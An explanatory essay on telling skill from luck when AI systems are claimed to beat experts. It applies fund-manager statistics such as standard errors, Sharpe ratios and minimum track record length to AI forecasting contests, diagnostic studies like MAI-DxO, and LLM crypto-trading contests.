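# Judging claims of superhuman AI performance from short or selected track records

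## What a track record can show about skill and luck

A track record is a set of scored results offered as evidence of ability, such as a fund manager's yearly returns, a forecaster's past predictions, or a diagnostic program's readings of a few hundred scans. Any such result reflects both skill, which should recur on new cases of the same kind, and luck, which depends on the cases, outcomes or opponents that happened to come up. Developers and journalists now cite track records to show that AI systems beat experts at forecasting, trading, diagnosis and games, often based on a few weeks of results or a few dozen cases. Investors have struggled for decades to tell skill from luck in fund managers' returns, and financial economists have built tools to help.

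Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), for example, reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, in which entrants predict elections, conflicts and other news.

To weigh that claim, a reader needs to know the comparator (the person, team, market price or system that the AI is said to beat), the cases, the score, the period, and how many other attempts were made. The comparator was an open field, since Metaculus (2026) invites forecasters "new and experienced" to enter. There are about fifty cases a season, according to the July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which also warns that every forecasting competition involves "a heavy dose of luck". The period was one summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville,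 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, when a bot had 661 points and the best human had 621. Whether a 40-point lead is large depends on how much scores vary from question to question, which leaderboard totals do not show. The other attempts include every other bot that entered and every earlier season that the bots lost. One entry from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring but had fallen to fortieth partway through the summer. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than the results of stringent contests.

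### How far luck can move a result

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an AI test as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar questions. Skill is then the average score the system would get on the whole pool, and luck is the difference between that average and its score on the questions drawn. We can't observe this difference from a single test, but we can easily estimate its typical size with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions.

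Suppose a program reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from 72% to 88%. If testers repeatedly built intervals this way, about 95% of them would contain the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scans.

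The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but often they are not. In one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence.

Suppose specialists get 75% of such scans right in the long run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program were no better than the specialists. A program with a true accuracy of 75% would get 80 or more out of 100 right about 15% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.15, well above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. This differs from the probability that the program is no better than the specialists, which also depends on how plausible an advantage was before the test.

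The test also has not shown that the program and the specialists are equal, because it could easily miss a real difference. The program needs 83 correct answers to get a p-value below 0.05. If its true accuracy is 80%, five points above the specialists', it has only a 27% chance of reaching 83. This probability of detecting a real difference of a given size is called statistical power.

The same difficulty arises with real data. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus ran a second contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two sides were truly equal, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in more than nine samples out of ten. Under the usual normal approximation, the p-value implies a standard error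 of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from professionals 6.5 points ahead to bots 6 points ahead. This interval excludes a lead close to the 20 points that the professionals held in the second quarter of 2025, but it doesn't show which side is better now.

### Two scores: Brier and Sharpe

The Brier score is the usual measure of probability forecasts. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen, and 20% and 60% to two that do not, has squared gaps of 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.125. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and being certain and right every time scores 0.

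Some published scores are Brier scores in another form. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, rates forecasters on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always guesses 50-50 scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 68.8 for the best AI system. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Each forecast is then off by 0.311, which makes the Brier score about 0.097. By the same arithmetic, the AI system's Brier score is less than 0.001 worse. A Brier score means little without a comparator on questions of the same difficulty, since anyone can score well on easy questions.

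Investors commonly measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) reports that from January 1984 to September 2006 the US stock market returned an average of 0.64% a month more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 4.36%. The monthly Sharpe ratio was therefore 0.64 / 4.36, or about 0.15. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.5.

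Those 273 months give only a rough estimate of the market's average. The standard error is 4.36 / √273, or 0.26%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12% to 1.16% a month. Even with almost 23 years of data, the upper end is nearly ten times the lower. With a single year of data, the standard error would be 1.26%, about twice the average being estimated.

### A thousand managers

Returns this noisy would eventually have made investors consider luck. They did so early because they also had a very large number of funds to judge, cheap index funds to compare them with, and databases of returns going back to the 1960s. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) calls finding funds that beat the market one of the oldest problems in finance. With thousands of funds, some will beat the market by luck alone.

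Luck alone can produce a perfect ten-year record in a large enough group. If 1,000 managers have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, independently of the others, then a particular manager's chance of winning ten years running is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The expected number of perfect records is 1,000 / 1,024, or about one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Another ten or so managers will probably have lost to the market only once.

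Suppose each of 1,000 fund managers has an even chance of winning each year, and one wins ten years in a row. An investor who picked that manager in advance would have strong evidence of skill, with a p-value of about 0.001. An investor who found the same manager afterwards, by searching the list for the best record, would have almost none, because about one perfect record is expected by chance among 1,000 managers. The manager's chance of winning in year eleven is still one half. Later investors may not see how many managers there were, since many of the other 999 may have closed their funds and dropped out of the data (survivorship bias). Enough tests will always produce some impressive results by chance, a problem known as multiple testing, and *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a correction for it in Sharpe ratios.

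### Real funds against funds with no skill

Unlike independent coin tosses, real funds tend to rise and fall together, so Fama and French used data from real funds to model unskilled managers. For each of 3,156 actively managed US stock funds, they estimated alpha, the average return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar exposures would have earned. They then divided each alpha by its standard error to get a t-statistic, because a large alpha from a short or erratic record is less reliable.

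Next they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. This kept each fund's pattern of good and bad months but made its true alpha exactly zero, so a high alpha in the simulations that followed could only come from luck. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random from the 273 calendar months, allowing repeats, and re-estimated every fund's alpha on those months. They used the same months for every fund within a simulation to preserve the funds' tendency to move together.

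The table compares t-statistics from the simulations with those of the real funds. The 95th percentile, for example, is the t-statistic that 95% of funds fall below.

| Percentile of funds | Simulated, true alpha zero | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
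| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile and matched them only at the very top. Even an alpha of zero after fees takes enough skill to cover a fund's costs. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the data, a record that would impress most clients. But the 90th percentile was even higher in about nine of every ten simulations. Fama and French concluded that most funds even at that level had a negative true alpha after fees.

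Before fees, by contrast, both ends of the real distribution are more extreme than luck alone would usually produce, so some managers appear to add value and others to destroy it. The evidence that some add value is moderate. About 8% of the simulations produced a 95th percentile at least as high as the real one, and about 3% produced a 99th percentile at least as high as the real one.

To estimate the amount of skill, Fama and French reran the simulations with known amounts of alpha added. The best match came when true alphas had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average standard error of a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year. These figures imply that skill accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in measured alphas, and luck for the rest. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, cites a separate analysis by Cornell in which noise made up about 92% of the differences between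 funds.

Data on a large population can show that skill exists without identifying who has it. With over 3,000 funds, Fama and French narrowed the spread of true alpha to between 0.75% and 1.75% a year. But they could not tell which of the top funds were good and which were bad but lucky, and they expected a portfolio of low-cost index funds to do about as well in future as the top 3% of past winners.

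Fama and French's test may have been too hard for funds to pass. It included funds with as few as eight months of returns, and its simulations, which drew months at random, often gave such a fund fewer months of data than it really had. Harvey and Liu found that these small samples produce extreme t-statistics, which make the simulated lucky funds look better than they should and hide real skill. Fama and French had expected funds that were given too many months to roughly offset this effect, but Harvey and Liu found that they do not. An earlier method, published by Kosowski and colleagues in 2006, has the opposite fault and finds skill where there is none. After correcting the Fama and French procedure, Harvey and Liu obtained results somewhere between the two. We can therefore be less sure that hardly any managers earn their fees than that it is hard to tell which ones do.

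### From fund managers to AI systems

The probability of succeeding by luck is calculated the same way for a bot as for a fund manager, and AI contests also have many entrants. For example, 274 bots took part in the Metaculus contest that Wilson describes. Investing differs from some AI tasks because, before costs, investors can beat the market only at the expense of other investors, so they cannot all do it. The same limit applies to AIs that trade, but diagnostic programs can all improve at once.

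AI is easier to test than human managers are, because a language model can answer a test again in minutes, whereas nobody can rerun 1984 to 2006 with the same managers. But repetition reduces only part of the luck in a test score. Miller splits that luck into variation in the model's answers to a given question, which repetition reduces, and variation from which questions are on the test, which it doesn't. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions. These are easy to write in arithmetic, but new forecasting questions become available only as fast as news events occur, and each event has only one outcome however often the model predicts it.

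Giving the AI and the expert the same questions also reduces the number of questions needed. A hard set lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than it would with separate sets. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula shows that the variance of the difference is halved. ForecastBench's near-tie doesn't have this advantage because, as Harford points out, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different ones since.

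The average fund in the Fama and French sample had 112 months of returns, and no AI model stays in use for nearly that long. In May 2026 the state of the art was Gemini 3.1, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists the release of GPT-6.2 Astra under 19 November. A long AI record is therefore usually the record of a series of models, and its average can make the current system look too weak, which seldom happens with a fund. Across the six seasons that Wilson lists, the bot team trailed the professionals by an average of about ten points, but in the two most recent it trailed by 1.25 and 0.26.

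## Fix what is being claimed: which experts, which cases, which score

A system that beats the average doctor may still lose to the best doctor, to a team of specialists, or to the same average doctor with a textbook. Medical studies have tested AI systems against doctors under quite different rules, so they show how much the choice of comparison group, cases and score matters.

### A simulated panel against doctors working alone

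In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, and announced it in a post called *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Reuters reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on complex cases (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues introduced the test in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, each a long write-up of a puzzling patient, including the final diagnosis. They turned each one into a simulated encounter that opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests, and commits to one diagnosis.

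A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available", from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

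MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, and the other three argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the work. With OpenAI's o3 model, the panel diagnosed 80% of cases correctly. The most accurate version, which runs several panels in parallel and chooses among their answers, reached 85.5%.

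For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone through a text chat, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the original cases and their answers are online. They averaged 19.9%.

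Luck can't explain a gap of 60 points. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the standard error of a percentage based on 56 cases is at most 6.7 points. The mismatch in cases didn't inflate the AI's lead either, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full 304. The lead is real, but the doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone from memory.

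### Better than which doctors?

For the *Science* version, Microsoft also tested doctors who could use textbooks and online references. These doctors scored 36% on the journal cases, doctors without references scored 22%, and MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Giving doctors the tools they would normally have reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. "Four times as accurate" was a fair summary of the preprint, but the claim became "more than twice as accurate", mostly because doctors could use references.

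The table sets out the comparisons from both versions.

| Comparator | Cases | Comparator's score | MAI-DxO's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 generalists, no references (2025) | Journal cases | 19.9% | 80% to 85.5% |
| Best of those 21 (2025) | Journal cases | 41% | 80% to 85.5% |
| Generalists, no references (2026) | Journal cases | 22% | 83% |
| Generalists with references (2026) | Journal cases | 36% | 83% |
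| Generalists (2026) | Emergency department cases | 47% | 80% |
| o3 without the panel (2025) | Journal cases | 78.6% | 80% to 85.5% |

The best of the 21 doctors scored about twice the average, although some of that lead was probably luck, since each doctor completed only about 36 cases. MAI-DxO scored about twice as high as the best doctor. On these cases and under these rules, the preprint therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO did better than any of the generalists tested, which is stronger than the claim that it did better than the average generalist.

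Neither version included a team of specialists, which a hospital would usually assemble for patients like these. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a whole hospital-like team. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of finding the right diagnosis, at least one would find it in 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of cases. Real doctors tend to miss the same cases, which would lower that figure, and the group would still have to recognise the right answer when someone proposed it. But specialists would probably start well above 20% on diseases in their own field. The study doesn't show whether a team would score 50% or 90%. The AI did have something like a team, since its best result came from several simulated panels.

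The doctors may also have worked faster than they would with a real patient. They had no time limit but were asked to finish as many cases as they could during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The last row of the table is about a different claim, that Microsoft's panel improves on the model inside it. Plain o3 with a short prompt already scored 78.6%, so most of the lead over doctors came from OpenAI's model. The standard panel raised o3's accuracy to 81.9%. That gain was not statistically significant, but the gain from running several panels was. The clearer benefit was lower testing costs. One version of the panel matched o3's accuracy while ordering about $2,400 of tests per patient instead of $7,850. A hospital that already had o3 would care more about how the panel compares with o3 than how it compares with doctors.

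### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The *New England Journal* cases are chosen to be difficult and instructive, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour. In an ordinary clinic, a common disease is usually the best guess. Experienced generalists rely on that, and they lose points for it on cases that editors picked because they were surprising. Family doctors also rarely have to make the final diagnosis. A family doctor who suspects cancer, for example, refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the tests that settle it. So a score of 20% on these cases doesn't mean that generalists misdiagnose four patients in five.

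The 2026 version added 325 records of emergency department admissions, which are closer to everyday medicine. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the journal cases and 80.3% on the emergency ones, while the doctors scored 36.1% and 46.8%. The lead fell from 47 points to about 33, mostly because the doctors did better. It is still large enough to answer the suspicion that the AI has an advantage only on rare diseases. It may or may not shrink further on patients with routine complaints.

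Every patient in the journal set was ill. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure false positives, the cases in which a system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease, and that a system catches eight of them. If it also suspects serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it will raise about 50 false alarms along with its eight correct warnings. A system that caught the same eight patients and raised no false alarms would get the same score on a test containing only the ten sick patients.

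### What counts as a correct answer

MAI-DxO had to name one disease. A language model called the Judge graded the answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis, and a 4 or higher counted as correct because at a 4 the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the AI and half from the doctors, and disagreed with the Judge on five. In four of those, they thought it was too strict. The grading was therefore fairly reliable, but a stricter threshold of 5 would have lowered everyone's accuracy, and not necessarily by the same amount.

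Earlier work on AMIE, a conversational medical AI from Google, also used *New England Journal* cases, but the system received a summary of the whole case at once and listed ten possible diagnoses. A longer list can only raise the chance of including the right one, so a percentage from that test can't be compared with MAI-DxO's.

The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. A differential diagnosis is a list of possible diagnoses that doctors use to decide what to rule out. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found language models accurate at final diagnoses but worse at producing differentials. The study's main measure was the area of a polygon whose five corners mark a model's scores in five areas of clinical reasoning. A model that scored 80% in all five would fill only 64% of the full polygon, so this measure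 gives a lower score than a simple average would.

A later study of AMIE, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compared it with 21 primary care doctors on simulated scenarios. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026), AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning about patient management and beat them on the accuracy of its treatments and tests and on how well its plans followed clinical guidelines. Someone could accurately report either a tie or a win, depending on which score they chose. The guideline score also needs care, because a doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason loses points.

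### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues came closer to real practice in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026. They ran six experiments with an OpenAI model. Some used written teaching cases, and another used the actual records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department.

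The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who practise unsupervised) each proposed diagnoses from the text available at three points: triage on arrival, first contact with a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors rated the answers without knowing which came from the model. The model did at least as well as the physicians at all three points, and its lead was greatest at triage. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, its triage diagnoses were correct or nearly correct for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave the comparison as 67% against "55% for physicians", presenting one doctor's score as the score for physicians in general.

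With 76 patients, these percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 correct answers. The model's lead over the better physician is nine patients, or 11.8 points. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate groups of patients, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.671 × 0.329 / 76 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 points. The 95% interval runs from the physician 4 points ahead to the model 27 points ahead, and the p-value is about 0.13. Against the other physician, the gap is 17.1 points, with an interval from about 2 to 33 and a p-value of about 0.03.

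The model and the physicians diagnosed the same patients, so a paired test is more appropriate than one for separate groups, and it can give quite a different answer. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the patients whom one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help show which is better. If the model and the physician were equally good, each of those patients would be equally likely to favour either one.

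The published percentages determine the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, which is nine patients, but not the total number of disagreements. Every row below is consistent with scores of 51 and 42 out of 76.

| Only the model was right | Only the physician was right | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 34 | 25 | 0.30 |

The model's lead over the better physician is significant at the usual 5% level only if that physician was right about no more than four of the patients the model got wrong. Anyone with the results for each patient could easily check this. Without those results, readers can't tell whether the two percentages are strong evidence that the model is better or hardly any evidence at all.

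The uncertainty discussed so far is about whether the model would still lead these two physicians on another 76 patients. Two physicians are very little evidence about whether it would lead others. Their average was 52.6%. If we treat them as a random sample of attending physicians, the standard error of that average is 2.6 points, but with only two observations a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. It runs from 19% to 86%, which includes scores much better than the model's. Few people would believe either extreme, but that is because of what they already know about doctors. Adding a thousand patients would show much more precisely how the model compares with these two physicians, but it would add little evidence about how it compares with others.

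MAI-DxO's lead in Microsoft's study is far too large to be luck, but the doctors it was compared with had to tackle cases they would normally refer to someone else. Brodeur and colleagues used ordinary emergency patients, and their result is more relevant to practice but much less certain. Both studies tested the model on text alone, so neither shows how it would do with a patient in the room. The OpenAI model in the emergency study also dates from 2024, and AI has changed more than doctors have since then, so a weak result for that model is poor evidence about what current models can do.

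### AI alone, doctors alone, or both

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in August 2026, makes the much broader claim that AI working alone is likely to give better care than either doctors or doctors using AI, at least in medicine's cognitive tasks. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and his co-authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. The paper reviews articles published since January 2024 and concludes that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and colleagues expect superior autonomous AI to be ready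 for some, "maybe many", real medical workflows by 2030 (quoted in Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they cite are simulations instead of blinded trials, and that some contradict their conclusion. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's report on the dispute, gives Whyte's example, a February article which found that most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. This finding bears directly on the first of the five tasks, because a model can do well when a researcher describes the symptoms clearly and still do badly when a worried patient leaves out the important one.

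The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise called the claim of superiority unproven, because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel accepts that only a few did. In comments to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel said such studies are hard to run because rules on regulation, liability and payment are lacking. This may well explain why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't replace that evidence. Emanuel's better reply is that the article is a forecast about four years from now, when AI will have improved further. The objection about simulations is weaker against a forecast, but it still applies to the statement that AI has already caught up.

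Adding a doctor could make the care worse. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor reviews every answer. The doctor helps by correcting some of the 20 wrong answers and does harm by overruling some of the 80 right ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if the doctor is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If the AI is right about 95 patients, the doctor has to be more than 19 times as likely. As AI improves, a reviewer needs to be better at spotting which answers are wrong, but a doctor who can do that still helps, however accurate the AI is.

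Randomised trials give mixed evidence on whether doctors can benefit from using an AI that outperforms them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, includes work by Goh and colleagues in its list of comparisons of doctors and AI. In their 2024 trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little of its advantage. But in a 2025 trial by the same group, on decisions about how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

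Both trials randomly assigned doctors and scored their answers to written cases. They did not measure whether any patient recovered sooner or avoided harm. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA article, Ranji (2026) urges caution for a related reason. Researchers traditionally study healthcare quality by looking at structure, processes and outcomes. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and it improves the outcome only if the right treatment exists and the patient gets it in time and takes it.

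Some of the dispute would remain even with perfect data on diagnosis. Wachter, a physician whose book the JAMA article criticises, agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a doctor's work consists of diagnosing and choosing treatments, and how much patients will go on valuing the rest. Until people settle those questions, "better care" has no single score.

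Microsoft plans to at least replace the simulated patients with real ones in its next study. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston would talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Putting the claim in one sentence

A claim of skill is a prediction about new cases, and anyone making one should be able to fill in this form:

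*On new [cases], [system], using [information and tools], will beat [experts], using [information and tools], by at least [margin], according to [scoring rule].*

For the emergency study, it might read:

*On new patients at the same Boston emergency department, the OpenAI model, using only the text available at triage, will beat the average attending physician, using the same text and no AI, by at least 5 percentage points, according to the share of patients for whom blinded doctors rate its diagnosis correct or nearly correct.*

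The 5-point margin is only an example, and people who intend to use the system should choose one large enough to matter to them. Someone could test this longer claim next month, and a clear failure would be easy to recognise. "AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses" doesn't specify whether beating one physician at one stage of a visit would be enough. The results from the 76 patients support the longer claim but don't establish it. The model led both physicians by more than 5 points, but both unpaired intervals include smaller leads, and two physicians are too few to represent the average physician.

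## Check whether the record is long enough

Even a claim with clearly specified experts, cases and score can rest on too few results. The number needed depends on how much the results vary and how large the claimed advantage is. For investment returns, the calculation starts with the standard error of the Sharpe ratio.

### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio divides an average by a standard deviation, and a short record gets both slightly wrong. Let μ and σ be the true mean and standard deviation of a strategy's daily excess returns, so that its true daily Sharpe ratio is SR = μ/σ. If the mean in the record is too high by a small amount a, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is too high by b, then the ratio in the record is too high by about

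a/σ − SR × b/(2σ²).

Over n independent days, a has variance σ²/n, b has variance (k − 1)σ⁴/n, and their covariance is sσ³/n. Here s is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when the extreme days are mostly losses, and k is their kurtosis, which is high when the distribution has fat tails. A normal distribution has s = 0 and k = 3. Combining the three terms gives

standard error of SR ≈ √[(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) / n].

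The 1 comes from error in the mean and the last term from error in the volatility. The skewness term accounts for the fact that the two errors can occur together. A record that misses a rare large loss has too high an average and too low a volatility, and both errors raise the ratio.

If returns are normally distributed, the part in round brackets becomes 1 + SR²/2, which is barely above 1 for daily data. The standard error of the annual ratio is then close to 1/√T, where T is the length of the record in years, so after one year it is about 1. Measuring returns every minute instead of every day gives many more observations, but the ratio per observation shrinks to match, so the annual ratio is no more certain.

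### Minimum track record length

Bailey and López de Prado built their deflated Sharpe ratio on an earlier tool, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which compares the ratio in the record with a benchmark SR*:

PSR = Φ[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)].

SR is now the ratio in the record, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A strategy with an annual ratio of 1 after one year has a PSR of about 84% against a benchmark of zero. The probability that the true ratio exceeds the benchmark also depends on how plausible an edge was beforehand, so the PSR, like a p-value, can't give that probability by itself, although people usually describe the PSR that way.

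Solving the same formula for n gives the minimum track record length:

n = 1 + [1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z / (SR − SR*)]².

For one-sided 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With 252 trading days in a year, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is a daily ratio of 1/√252, or 0.063. If the benchmark is zero and daily returns are normally distributed, the formula gives 1 + 1.002 × (1.645/0.063)², or about 684 trading days, which is 2.7 years. An annual ratio of 2 needs only 173 trading days, because doubling the ratio cuts the required length to about a quarter. A higher benchmark requires a longer record. Showing that a ratio of 1 beats the US stock market's long-run ratio of 0.5, instead of zero, takes almost 11 years.

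These lengths apply to an observed ratio. A strategy whose true ratio is 1 has only about an even chance of an observed ratio of 1 or more, so after 2.7 years it would pass the test about half the time. It would need about 6.2 years to have an 80% chance of passing.

Rare large losses make the required record longer. Suppose that, on average, a strategy earns the same small amount on 99 days out of 100 and loses about 43 times that amount on the other day. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 2, but its skewness is about −9.8 and its kurtosis about 98. The minimum length is 449 trading days, compared with 173 for normally distributed returns with the same Sharpe ratio.

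Even this correction works only if the losses have shown up in the data. The strategy has an 18% chance of going 173 days without a loss, and its record would then show steady gains and no volatility. If the rare loss were 99 times the daily gain, the strategy would make nothing on average, but its record before the first loss would look the same.

### Seventeen days of crypto trading

Nof1, an AI research lab, runs Alpha Arena, a trading contest for language models. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news, and chose whether to open a position, close one or hold. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts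 for betting on rising or falling prices with borrowed money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, puts the maximum leverage at 20 times, at which a 5% move against a position wipes out the money behind it.

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reported that Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported that DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at its peak. Then the market turned. The table compares the final balances calculated from the gains and losses in Protos with those posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

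| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Founder's post (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two lists match on the winners and differ by up to about $1,300 on the losers. The six models together lost 28% of their money, according to the Protos figures.

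A 17-day record would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 8 to pass the test at 95% confidence, even if returns were normally distributed. Nof1 had warned in advance that "early successes may be the result of luck" and listed the short period and small samples among the season's flaws. It had also seen the rankings change between trial runs.

While the two leading models were still far ahead, *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared their results with those of a program that traded the same six assets at random, with similar leverage and about as often. About 10% of the program's runs did as well as the best model had done by then. A simulation suits such a short and volatile contest because it doesn't assume normally distributed returns. The 10% is the chance for one random trader, so it doesn't account for the best model having been picked from six. By the end of the contest, Ross could see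 no sign that any of the six was doing better than random.

Nof1 ran a larger contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four versions of the contest, and each model had a separate $10,000 account in each version. One version enforced strict limits on losses, another showed the models their rivals' balances, and a third allowed maximum leverage. Sina reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money and that the whole group lost about a third of its capital. Grok 4.20 did best, with a gain of 34.6% in the version that showed rivals' balances and 12.1% across all four. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades but made 1,418 in one part of Season 1.5.

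Season 2 had still not begun by late November 2026. It will let models search the web and think for longer, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Jim Moran, who writes the Flat Circle blog, told ThinkAdvisor that most of these public experiments are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Sina reports that Moran has tracked 11 AI trading contests and that the median model made money in only two.

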